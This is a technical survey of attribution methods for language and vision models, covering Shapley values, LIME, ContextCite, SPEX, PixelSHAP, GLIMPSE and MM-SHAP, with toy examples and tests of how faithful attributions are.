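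These axioms are enough to derive the toy result. Additivity lets us treat the terms $2g$, $-0.5n$ and $-3ng$ as separate models. The dummy axiom and efficiency assign the first term entirely to "good" and the second to "not". Symmetry splits the third equally, so each word gets −1.5 from it. This rules out assigning the whole −3 to "not", which one could argue for because "not" reverses "good". That assignment would give 2 for "good" and −3.5 for "not", which also add up to −1.5.

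The exact calculation needs the target for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ features. This takes about a million runs for 20 features and about $10^{30}$ for 100. The usual estimate adds the features one by one in random orders and averages the changes in the target. Each order gives one measurement per feature, and these measurements add up to the correct total. But 100 orders of 100 sentences still take about 10,000 runs, and the scores have sampling error. Kernel SHAP, also common, estimates the values with a specially weighted linear regression on sampled subsets.

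Shapley values also split credit among repeated pieces of information. If ten sentences state the same fact, each gets a tenth of the credit, and a reader who checks only the highest scores could overlook the fact.

### RISE and LIME

RISE hides random parts of a picture many times and scores each pixel by the average target over the masks that leave it visible. If all four ways of hiding or keeping the two toy words are equally likely, the score for "good" is the average of 2 and −1.5, which is 0.25, and the score for "not" is −1. Subtracting the average over the masks that hide each word gives 0.5 and −2, the same as the Shapley values. With more features, these differences usually don't match the Shapley values, because masks that hide each feature with a probability of one half mostly leave about half the features visible, while the Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total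 weight.

LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the attribution. With equal weights on the four toy phrases, the coefficients are again 0.5 and −2. If the empty phrase gets almost no weight, the fit depends almost entirely on the other three phrases, which a linear model can match exactly with coefficients of −1 and −3.5, the same values as in leave-one-out.

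Between these extremes, the sign of the coefficient for "good" depends on how fast the weights fall as words are removed. If the single-word phrases get half the weight of "not good" and the empty phrase gets a tenth, the coefficient is −0.4. A LIME user who sets this weighting is therefore choosing between different questions, often without realising it.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

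A model needs some input in place of the missing features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three definitions of $v(S)$. The simplest replaces the missing features with fixed reference values. The marginal value draws replacements at random from the data, regardless of the remaining features. The conditional value draws replacements only from examples whose values match those of the remaining features.

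Suppose the toy model's data consists of four phrases, of which two are empty, one is "good" and one is "not good", and we remove "good" from "not good". With the empty phrase as the reference, the effect of "good" is −1, as before. With marginal draws, "good" comes back half the time, which shrinks its effect to −0.5. Conditional draws use only phrases that contain "not". The only such phrase is "not good", so "good" always comes back and its effect is 0.

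The −1 describes the model's output for "not" alone, a phrase that never occurs in this data. The 0 reflects what the words reveal about each other, since any phrase that contains "not" also contains "good". Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional values agree only when the features are independent, which is not true of words in a sentence or neighbouring patches of a picture.

The simplest way to remove part of a picture is to set its pixels to zero, which usually makes them black. Like a black baseline, this barely changes a black horse, and on a white horse it adds a dark shape with sharp edges that may affect the classifier. Blurring preserves colours and coarse shapes, so it measures only the contribution of fine detail. For example, it would make a watermark illegible but leave a horse still looking like a large animal.

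Resampling fills the region with content from other pictures. Filling the watermarked corner from other PASCAL horse pictures would put a watermark back about a fifth of the time, so the watermark's score would be roughly a fifth lower than if the replacement never contained one.

Deleting a word from a text shifts the words after it, and the remaining words may form a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the other words in their original positions, but text generators, unlike BERT, usually aren't trained with one. Blocking attention to the word in every layer also preserves those positions. All three methods can produce inputs unlike the training data, which also complicates tests of attributions.

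### Scoring the sentences of a long prompt

Even leave-one-out takes a lot of computation when a prompt has hundreds of sentences. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by assuming that only a few sentences matter for any one statement. It deletes each sentence with probability one half and records the probability $p$ of the original answer. After repeating this several times, it fits a linear model to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, unlike a probability. The fit uses the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero.

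In one example, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 runs. An ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but the lasso can often find the few that are large. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

The researchers tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with question answering and news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed leave-one-out, average attention, gradients and text similarity at identifying sentences whose removal made the answer less probable. They also hid malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite gave these the highest score more than 95% of the time. A high-scoring sentence doesn't necessarily support the answer. If the model misread a sentence, ContextCite should identify it, while a search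 for supporting evidence might find nothing.

AT2, a later method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, avoids repeating these runs for every answer. It learns how much the attention weights of each head indicate about the effect of removing text. If $a_h(s)$ is the attention weight of head $h$ on sentence $s$, averaged over the answer's tokens, the sentence's score is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

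The coefficients $\theta_h$ are the same for all prompts. To learn them, the researchers ran the model on 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, blocking attention to the removed tokens. This took about 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single pass. After about 2,000 answers, the method has used less total compute than 32 runs for every answer would, even including training.

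On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each answer using many removals. It worked about equally well with training examples from the task at hand and from a generic dataset. However, it requires the model's attention weights and separate coefficients for each model.

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute needed for leave-one-out, for instance by running it on a smaller model instead of the one under study. But the smaller the substitute, the less faithful its scores were to the original model.

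### Searching for interactions

ContextCite and AT2 give each sentence one score and add the scores up, which works poorly if an answer needs two sentences together. Suppose the target is 4 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit to the four combinations gives each sentence a coefficient of 2 and predicts a target of 1 when only one is present, so the scores don't show that each sentence is useless without the other.

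Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately gave "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the positive meaning comes from the combination. SPEX scores combinations by writing the target as a sum over all sets of features:

$$f(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

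Here $S$ is the set of features present, and $F(T)$ is a coefficient for the combination $T$. The formula is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. In the toy model, the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −0.25 for "good", 1 for "not" and −0.75 for the pair. For "not good", the formula gives 0 + 0.25 − 1 − 0.75 = −1.5.

A hundred features have $2^{100}$ coefficients, but Kang and colleagues found that most are close to zero and that the large ones usually involve fewer than five features. SPEX uses this sparsity to search for the large coefficients without trying every combination. It chooses groups of masks so that sums of many coefficients can be computed from the outputs. Because few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.

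To identify that coefficient, SPEX repeats the group with some features switched between present and absent. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of the features in its combination have switched. Repeating this with different sets of switched features gives a pattern of signs that identifies the combination. Noise can flip some of the signs, so SPEX chooses the sets according to an error-correcting code, which makes it possible to identify the combination even when some signs are wrong.

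The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 to 1,000 features increases it by about half if the other settings stay the same. However, even 100 features require about 20,000 runs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

ProxySPEX cuts this about tenfold by using another regularity. When a combination of three features has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. In two tasks, dropping one feature from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX therefore fits boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, because such trees learn this kind of structure from relatively few examples. It then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough for film reviews and image captions,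 and one can compute Shapley values from them without running the original model again.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on Llama models with 8 billion parameters, a small sentiment classifier and CLIP. It predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso without interactions. Removing the features it selected also changed the output over 20% more. ProxySPEX needed a tenth as many runs as SPEX, but it was only about three times faster for the sentiment classifier and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

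The measure of prediction here is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Butler and colleagues mention that SHAP can have a negative $R^2$, but a low $R^2$ doesn't show that the Shapley values are incorrect. In the toy model, even the exact Shapley values reach only 0.31, compared with 0.65 for the best linear fit and 1 with the interaction included. Both additive versions use the coefficients 0.5 and −2, but the Shapley version must start from the empty phrase's score of 0, while the linear fit can start from 0.75.

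It is less clear whether the combinations help people understand a model. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. They also checked its combinations against human annotations that listed the relevant text but not how its parts combine.

### Models that return only text

ContextCite and ProxySPEX need no gradients, but for generated text they need the probability of the original answer, which a commercial interface may not provide. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME to work without this probability. Its method, gSMILE, changes the words of a prompt, collects the new outputs and measures their distance from the original output. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. A weighted linear model then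 estimates how much each word contributes to this distance.

The same approach works for models that edit images from written instructions. But a distance is never negative, so it can't show whether a word made a particular statement more or less likely. It also combines changes in wording with changes in the facts, unless the distance measure separates them.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to give real pairs a lower number, called an energy, than mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences so that they have low energy when paired with the chosen part of the response, and the remaining sentences have high energy. After training, this second network can explain a response without calling the original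 model.

The selection depends on which inputs and outputs usually occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational rather than causal. For example, a prompt may contain the date of a battle that the model would have given from memory. The network may still select the sentence with the date because it fits the answer, even though deleting that sentence wouldn't change the answer. The researchers can also query the original model with shortened prompts during training, which should reduce this problem but requires more calls to the model.

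### Choosing a few image regions

One can look for a few regions of a picture that are sufficient for the prediction instead of scoring every pixel. Trying every set of 10 regions out of 49 would mean testing about 8 billion combinations. Greedy search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises a score the most. It needs only 1,225 evaluations to rank all 49.

*Less is More* (2024) based this search on the theory of submodular functions, which have diminishing returns. If a set $A$ is contained in a larger set $B$, a new region $r$ must add at least as much to $A$ as to $B$:

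$$F(A \cup \{r\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{r\}) - F(B)$$

If the score also starts at zero and never falls when a region is added, greedy search always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of that size. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) gives this result but notes that real networks may satisfy these conditions only approximately. For example, if a classifier needs both the head and the legs to recognise a horse, the legs add more to the score once the head is visible.

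*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the 2024 work, no longer assumes submodularity. Its score mainly rewards regions that preserve the model's representation of the target when shown alone and whose removal disrupts it. Smaller terms reward confident predictions and regions that differ from one another. Each round, the search picks the most useful region and one of the least useful, so it fills the ranking from both ends and needs 805 evaluations for 49 regions.

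Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, prove that a common version of this score can't be submodular except in a trivial case. Let $G(X)$ be the target when only the regions in $X$ are visible, and let $U$ be the set of all regions. The score is

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

Adding a region $r$ to the empty set raises the score by $G(\{r\}) - G(\varnothing) + G(U) - G(U \setminus \{r\})$, and adding it after all the others raises the score by the same amount. If returns can never increase as regions are added, as submodularity requires, they must stay constant, so every region would have to contribute a fixed amount regardless of the others. The 63% guarantee therefore doesn't justify greedy search with this score. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) still claims submodularity for its own scores, so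 one has to check whether the guarantee holds for each score.

PhaseWin also makes the search faster. It evaluates all the remaining regions, accepts the best one and sets aside those with much smaller gains. It then re-evaluates only the most promising candidates until their gains become small, and repeats the full pass. Gu and colleagues compared it with other methods on 5,000 ImageNet images that a large CLIP model classified correctly, each divided into 50 regions. The insertion score is the average probability of the class as regions are added in order of importance, and the deletion score is the average as they are removed in that order.

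| Method | Forward passes per picture | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Not reported | 0.421 | 0.501 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Not reported | 0.649 | 0.279 |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.316 |
| Greedy search | 1,736 | 0.824 | 0.139 |
| PhaseWin | 872 | 0.799 | 0.163 |

Greedy search and PhaseWin choose regions to maximise almost the same quantities that insertion and deletion measure, which explains some of their lead over the other methods. Comparing PhaseWin with greedy search is fairer because both maximise the same score. PhaseWin reached 97% of greedy search's insertion result with half the forward passes. An earlier paper, *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), reports that it kept over 95% of the faithfulness with about a fifth of the computation on object detection and related tasks.

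## Attribution in models that read images and text

When a model answers a question about a photograph, each word it writes can depend on regions of the photograph, on the question and on the words it has already written. Most such models read all three as one sequence of tokens.

An output word can also come from a bias the model learned in training, independent of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, give the example of models that answer "How many ...?" questions with "two" because that was the most frequent answer in training. This bias is not part of the input, so an attribution method can't score it separately. The method either attributes its effect to the words "How many" or leaves it in the model's output for the baseline input.

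### Hiding objects in the image

*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) introduced PixelSHAP, which computes Shapley values for whole objects in an image. It needs only the model's written answers, so it also works on commercial models. A detector lists the objects and a segmentation model outlines them. PixelSHAP then hides groups of objects, reruns the model with the same question and converts the original and new answers into embeddings. The value of a set of visible objects is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 if the answer hasn't changed.

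Suppose a model says that a dog is chasing a ball. The similarity is 1 when both the dog and the ball are visible, 0.7 when only the ball is, 0.3 when only the dog is, and 0.2 when neither is. The ball's Shapley value is the average of 0.7 − 0.2 and 1 − 0.3, which is 0.6, and the dog's is 0.2.

PixelSHAP saves queries by first hiding each object on its own, then hiding a limited number of random groups of objects. Goldshmidt reports a correlation of over 90% between the single-object effects and the full Shapley values. But scores based mainly on single removals handle duplicated evidence poorly, as leave-one-out does, for example when either of two pedestrians would justify the answer "a pedestrian is crossing".

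The shape of the mask used to hide an object also matters. A mask that follows the object's outline leaves a silhouette that the model may recognise, while a rectangle also covers parts of neighbouring objects. Goldshmidt compromises by using a rectangle but leaving the neighbouring objects within it visible.

To test PixelSHAP, Goldshmidt had GPT-4o write questions about photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, and name the object each question was about. With the compromise mask, PixelSHAP gave that object the highest score for 67% of the questions on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 61% on GPT-4o, 53% on an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and 50% on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. Always choosing the object nearest the centre was right 37% of the time. The paper's text claims a gain of 23 to 30 percentage points over this rule, but its results show a gain of 12 to 30.

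These percentages measure plausibility, because the reference is GPT-4o's judgment of which object a model should use. If LLaVA based its answer on a different object, PixelSHAP would be marked wrong for correctly identifying it. Goldshmidt interprets the commercial models' higher percentages as a sign that they attend more precisely to the relevant objects, but the test can't distinguish a model that uses other objects from an incorrect attribution.

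The effect on the models' answers was less impressive. Hiding the top-scoring object lowered the similarity by 21 to 28 points, depending on the model, compared with 24 for the largest object and 21 for the central one. Part of the drop is due to how much of the image is hidden. Plain rectangles caused the largest drops on all four models, although they were worse than the compromise mask at finding GPT-4o's object.

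### Combining gradients and attention over a whole answer

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) computes attributions from the model's attention weights and gradients, using one backward pass for each generated token. In every layer, it multiplies the attention weights by their gradients and discards negative products. It then averages over the heads, giving more weight to heads that attend where the gradients are large, and accumulates the results across layers, favouring later layers and those with larger gradients. The resulting scores estimate how much each image patch, question token and earlier answer token contributed to each generated token.

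A map for the whole answer has to combine the maps of its tokens. GLIMPSE gives token $t$ the weight

$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability for the token and $a_t$ is the average relevance of the question to it. If "mustard" has a probability of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.4, and "jar" has 0.5 and 0.2, the products are 0.36 and 0.10. "Mustard" then determines 78% of the combined image map.

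Shen tested GLIMPSE on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with VQA-HAT, a dataset of heatmaps that show which regions people attended to when answering questions about pictures. GLIMPSE's maps had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the human maps, compared with 0.17 for the next best method and 0.02 for raw attention. An earlier study with a perturbation method had found a correlation of −0.20 on the same dataset and concluded that these models use different regions from people. Shen used a different model and possibly different questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a single attribution method isn't enough to establish which regions a model uses.

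Shen measured the effect on the output separately, with a deletion score based on the model's confidence in its original answer, where lower is better. With up to 30% of the patches removed, GLIMPSE scored 0.617 and the best alternative scored 0.719. The human maps scored 0.589, so people identified the patches that mattered to the model slightly better than GLIMPSE did.

An attribution map can still differ from where people look when nothing is wrong. In one example, the model was asked what type of court a photograph showed and correctly answered that it was a clay tennis court. People had looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines, both of which the answer mentioned. PixelSHAP could have missed the surface and the lines if its detector had listed only the player and the racket.

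The comparison of GLIMPSE settings is more worrying, because Shen reports only their agreement with people. Removing the preference for later layers made the greatest difference, lowering the rank correlation from 0.25 to −0.17. Choosing settings by this measure risks favouring maps that look right over maps that would expose a shortcut such as the horse watermark.

### Image evidence that passes through earlier words

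The words of an answer can carry visual information forward, just as the "12" carried information about the boxes of apples, so measuring only direct contribution can understate an image patch's influence. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the evidence was an officer's cap, and its influence reached the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum of all paths.

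The method, VTRACE, adds up the paths with a matrix inverse much like the one in CAGE. It also addresses a problem with ranking image patches and words together. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two existing methods put no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Option letters, punctuation and words from the question took up much of the ranking.

VTRACE therefore sets the image's total score separately. It masks the image, the text and then both, records how far the log-probability of the answer falls each time, and uses Shapley values to divide the combined fall between image and text. It then rescales the patch scores to match the image's share. The generated words stay fixed throughout, so once "dogs" is in the answer, a later word that follows from it may depend very little on the image.

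Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and the deletion score by 18.0% when image and text tokens were ranked together. Most of the benefit came from tracing influence through the generated words. Removing that step lowered the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. VTRACE also did best on a smaller Qwen3-VL and on InternVL3.5.

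### The image's share and the text's share

MM-SHAP reduces an attribution to the proportion that belongs to each modality, meaning each type of input. It computes Shapley values $\phi_j$ for all image patches and text tokens together and adds up their sizes, ignoring the signs:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

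Measures before MM-SHAP judged how much a model relies on an image by the drop in accuracy after removing it. If a model misreads an image and would also be wrong without it, its accuracy doesn't change, so the image appears not to matter. MM-SHAP avoids this problem by measuring how the image affects the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to six older models that judge whether a caption fits an image. On a benchmark of captions with small errors, the text's average share of the attribution was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and 56% to 62% for four versions of ALBEF. These results contradicted earlier claims that such models all lean towards the same modality.

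Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, studied models that write answers. They rescaled the scores for each output token and averaged them over the answer. The average keeps the signs, so a patch's positive score for one word and negative score for another can cancel out. On 100 questions from VQA, a standard set of questions about photographs, the text share was between 85% and 97% for four models with 7 billion parameters. It fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers. Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the text-heavy answers come from training, from the architecture or from questions that reveal too much of the answer.

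A model can make substantial use of the image and still have a high text share, because the text includes the question, and without the question there is nothing to answer. Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.9 when asked for the colour of a car in a photograph, 0.3 with the question alone, and 0 without the question. With the image and the question as the only two features, the Shapley values are 0.3 for the image and 0.6 for the question. The text share is two thirds, although adding the image to the question triples the probability of "red". A text share of 90% would give more reason to suspect that the model barely uses the image, because the question alone would have to give "red" a probability of 0.72.

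But MM-SHAP adds up many small scores, so this reasoning doesn't apply to its shares. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, tested MM-SHAP on classifiers for which they knew which modality was used. They paired pictures of digits with text records containing an unrelated number, then trained one classifier to report the number in the picture and another to report the number in the text. Both were built on Gemma 3, a language model that also reads images. The table shows the average image share over 100 inputs and how often each method gave the larger share to the modality that the classifier used.

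| Method | Image share, picture classifier | Right modality | Image share, text classifier | Right modality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SHAP | 45% | 28% | 35% | 97% |
| Gradient times input | 84% | 94% | 77% | 12% |
| Kernel SHAP | 63% | 99.7% | 52% | 40% |
| InterSHAP | 91% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| CMA | 88% | 100% | 5% | 100% |

MM-SHAP assigned most of the credit to text even when the text had no bearing on the label, while gradient times input over-credited irrelevant images. MM-SHAP probably erred because it takes absolute values, which counts noise as contribution. If 30 irrelevant words have estimated scores of 0.01 or −0.01, the scores roughly cancel in an ordinary sum, but their absolute values add up to 0.3. A high MM-SHAP share for text is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the image.

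Unlike *MM-SHAP*, InterSHAP and CMA report the interaction between image and text separately. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) also argues for including interactions. CMA, by Hasić and colleagues, edits the image and the text until the prediction changes, then runs the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited inputs. The image's contribution is the effect of restoring only the original image, and the text's is defined the same way. The interaction is whatever these two effects leave unexplained.

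Hasić and colleagues also applied CMA to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 dermatology cases with five possible answers each. Between the cases with the shortest descriptions and those with the longest, the average image share fell from 42% to 16%, while the text share rose from 30% to 53%. This could be sensible, since a longer description may contain evidence that would otherwise have to come from the photograph. Unlike with the digit classifiers, though, no one knows the true shares.

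Other work also finds that text dominates. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) says earlier studies commonly found a preference for language. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) computed Shapley values for video, audio and text, and text had the highest value for models including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Omni. But it used accuracy as the target, so the values measure how much each input helped the models answer correctly, and they miss cases where a model relied on the video but misread it.

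### An object that is not in the picture

Attribution can help investigate why a model named an object that isn't there. When Shen asked Qwen2.5-VL what was in the dishes in a photograph, its answer included rice, a dark sauce, stir-fried vegetables and noodles, but there were no noodles. GLIMPSE's map for "noodles" highlighted a region where nothing looked like noodles. The model had also given the word a low probability, so the word had little weight in the map for the whole answer. For an error like this, as for a wrong date in a paragraph, it is therefore better to compute attribution for the single word than for the whole answer.

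The map for "noodles" fits at least two explanations. The model may have misidentified something in the highlighted region as noodles, or it may have added the word because noodles often go with rice and stir-fried vegetables. A heatmap usually shows each patch relative to the strongest one, so some region stands out even if the image had almost no influence on the word.

Editing the input can help distinguish between these explanations. Suppose "noodles" had a probability of 0.3, given the answer up to that point. If covering the highlighted region lowers it to 0.05, while covering other regions of the same size barely changes it, the model was probably misreading something in the highlighted region. If the probability stays near 0.3 when the photograph is replaced with an unrelated one, but falls when "stir-fried vegetables" is deleted from the answer, the earlier words were enough to produce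 that probability. Shen bases the diagnosis on the map and the low probability, without making edits of this kind.

Even a clear result would identify only what led the model to the word. Covering actual rice should lower the probability of "rice" in the same way, so someone still has to look at the picture to know which of the two foods is there.

A diffuse map is harder to interpret. The model may have used no particular region, or the evidence may be spread across the scene, as it would be for a question about the weather. The method can also make a map diffuse, since Shen found that poorly weighted early layers add noise. Shen suggests that instructing the model to locate the important regions before it answers can concentrate the maps, but these maps explain the response to a different prompt.

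A concentrated attribution map does not always reveal the mistake. When Qwen2.5-VL described a men's restroom as intended for both sexes, GLIMPSE highlighted the sinks. Shen concludes that the model gave too little weight to the urinals. But the model also wrote that the room "includes urinals and sinks", so it may well have recognised the urinals and drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

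## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

An attribution method returns scores for any model and any input, whether or not the scores match what the model computes. Editing a few photographs was enough to confirm that the Fisher vector model relied on the watermark. To compare methods over thousands of inputs, researchers automate such edits and summarize the results in a single number, which depends heavily on the edits they choose.

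### Removal tests

The deletion and insertion scores used to compare PhaseWin with other methods are removal tests. Deletion removes features from the input, starting with the highest-scoring one, and insertion adds them to an empty input in the same order. Each score is the average height of a curve that tracks the target as the features change. If the high-scoring features matter to the model, the target falls early in deletion and rises early in insertion.

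Suppose the target is the probability that the toy phrase "not good" is negative. Shapley values and leave-one-out both rank "not" first. Deleting the words in that order takes the probability from 0.82 to 0.12, then to 0.50 for the empty phrase. The three probabilities average 0.48. CP-LRP, which treats "not" as a fixed attention weight, ranks "good" first. Deleting "good" first gives 0.82, 0.62 and 0.50, which average 0.65. A lower average is better in the deletion test, so CP-LRP does worse.

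Insertion leads to the same conclusion, with averages of 0.65 for "not" first and 0.48 for "good" first. These are the same two numbers as for deletion, because adding "not" before "good" passes through the same phrases as deleting "good" before "not". *There is More to Attention* (2025) lists four versions of the test, since features can be deleted or inserted, starting from either end of the ranking. By the same argument, these give only two distinct measurements, unless deletion and insertion use different replacements for the missing features.

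Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a selected set of features $R$ instead of a full ranking. If $p$ is the probability of the original answer,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because the answer depends on it, and sufficiency near zero, because it supports the answer by itself. With "not" as the selection, comprehensiveness is 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.20. The two measures can conflict. If two sentences of a prompt state the same fact and the selection contains only one of them, sufficiency is close to zero, but so is comprehensiveness, because the other sentence still supports the answer when the selection is removed.

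None of these tests uses the values of the scores. For the toy score $f$, "good" has a Shapley value of 0.5 and a leave-one-out score of −1, yet the two methods have identical curves. Infidelity does test the values. It is the average squared error when one uses the scores $\phi_i$ to predict the effect of removing a set of features $S$:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x \setminus S)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

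The table compares the predictions for "not good" with the actual changes in the score.

| Words removed | Actual change | Shapley prediction | Leave-one-out prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| "not" | +3.5 | +2 | +3.5 |
| Both | +1.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 |

Removing "good" raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, although its positive Shapley value suggests that the score should fall. If the test removes only single words, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2.25. If it also removes both words together, with equal weight on all three cases, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, at 1.5 compared with 3 for leave-one-out. The attributions and the model are the same in both tests, so which method does better depends entirely on the choice of edits. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which applies infidelity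 to six language models, cautions that its size depends on the scale of the target and the strength of the perturbation. Infidelity is therefore most useful for comparing methods under the same setup.

Comparing different models is harder still, because a more confident model tends to have a higher curve throughout. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studied vision transformers after pruning 70% or 90% of their weights. Distillation, a form of retraining, raised the insertion score's lead over random maps by 0.05 and 0.03. But when the researchers divided the insertion score by the model's confidence in the intact image, the pruned models did worse than the unpruned model. *Saliency-R1* (2026) adjusts for scale by measuring each result relative to the model's log-likelihoods for a blank image and for the original image.

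### Masked inputs are out of distribution

The main objection to removal tests is that they give the model inputs unlike anything in its training data. If black squares cover a horse and the classifier's confidence falls, the reason may be that the horse is hidden or that the picture is full of black squares. A low deletion score is good evidence for an attribution only if confidence fell because the horse was hidden.

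In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions, and deleted patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed intensity: a black far darker than anything in the scans, an equally extreme white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged but blocked the model from attending to the patch.

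The table shows deletion scores for a random ranking and four attribution methods. Grad-CAM weights the model's internal activations by averaged gradients, while HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient. The other two combine gradients with attention weights.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
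| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. The model's confidence fell about equally fast whichever patches were covered in black. With attention masking, the best method beat random by 0.176. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the two best methods in every column, but which of them came first depended on the replacement used.

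Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking, partly because it separates the methods more clearly. That doesn't prove the test is valid, because a transformer trained only on complete images may also respond oddly to missing patches. The classifier labeled only 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may differ for a stronger model.

The same study found that comparisons with raw attention can also be unfair because raw attention is the same for every class. A method that explains "malignant" specifically has an advantage in a test that measures the probability of "malignant". Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the classes worsened its deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention's 0.407. Grad-CAM's lead over attention therefore came from its information about the class.

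Tests on text have similar problems. According to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), evaluations typically delete tokens or replace them with fixed values. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such tests are unreliable for large language models, which may refuse to answer when these edits make the text unnatural. A refusal lowers the probability of the original answer whether or not the deleted word was evidence for it.

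The same paper points out that a language model may ignore its input and answer from memory. Suppose a prompt contains a passage about Australia and asks for the country's capital. The model will probably answer "Canberra" with or without the passage. A removal test would then find that removing the passage has no effect, which is the correct result if the model never used it. But the test can't rule out that the model read the answer from the passage and turned to memory only when the passage was gone.

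### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR computes an attribution for every picture in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with a constant value. It then trains a new network on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Because the new network has seen blanked-out pixels throughout training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. The researchers repeated the training five times for each attribution method and each share of removed pixels to average out chance differences between runs.

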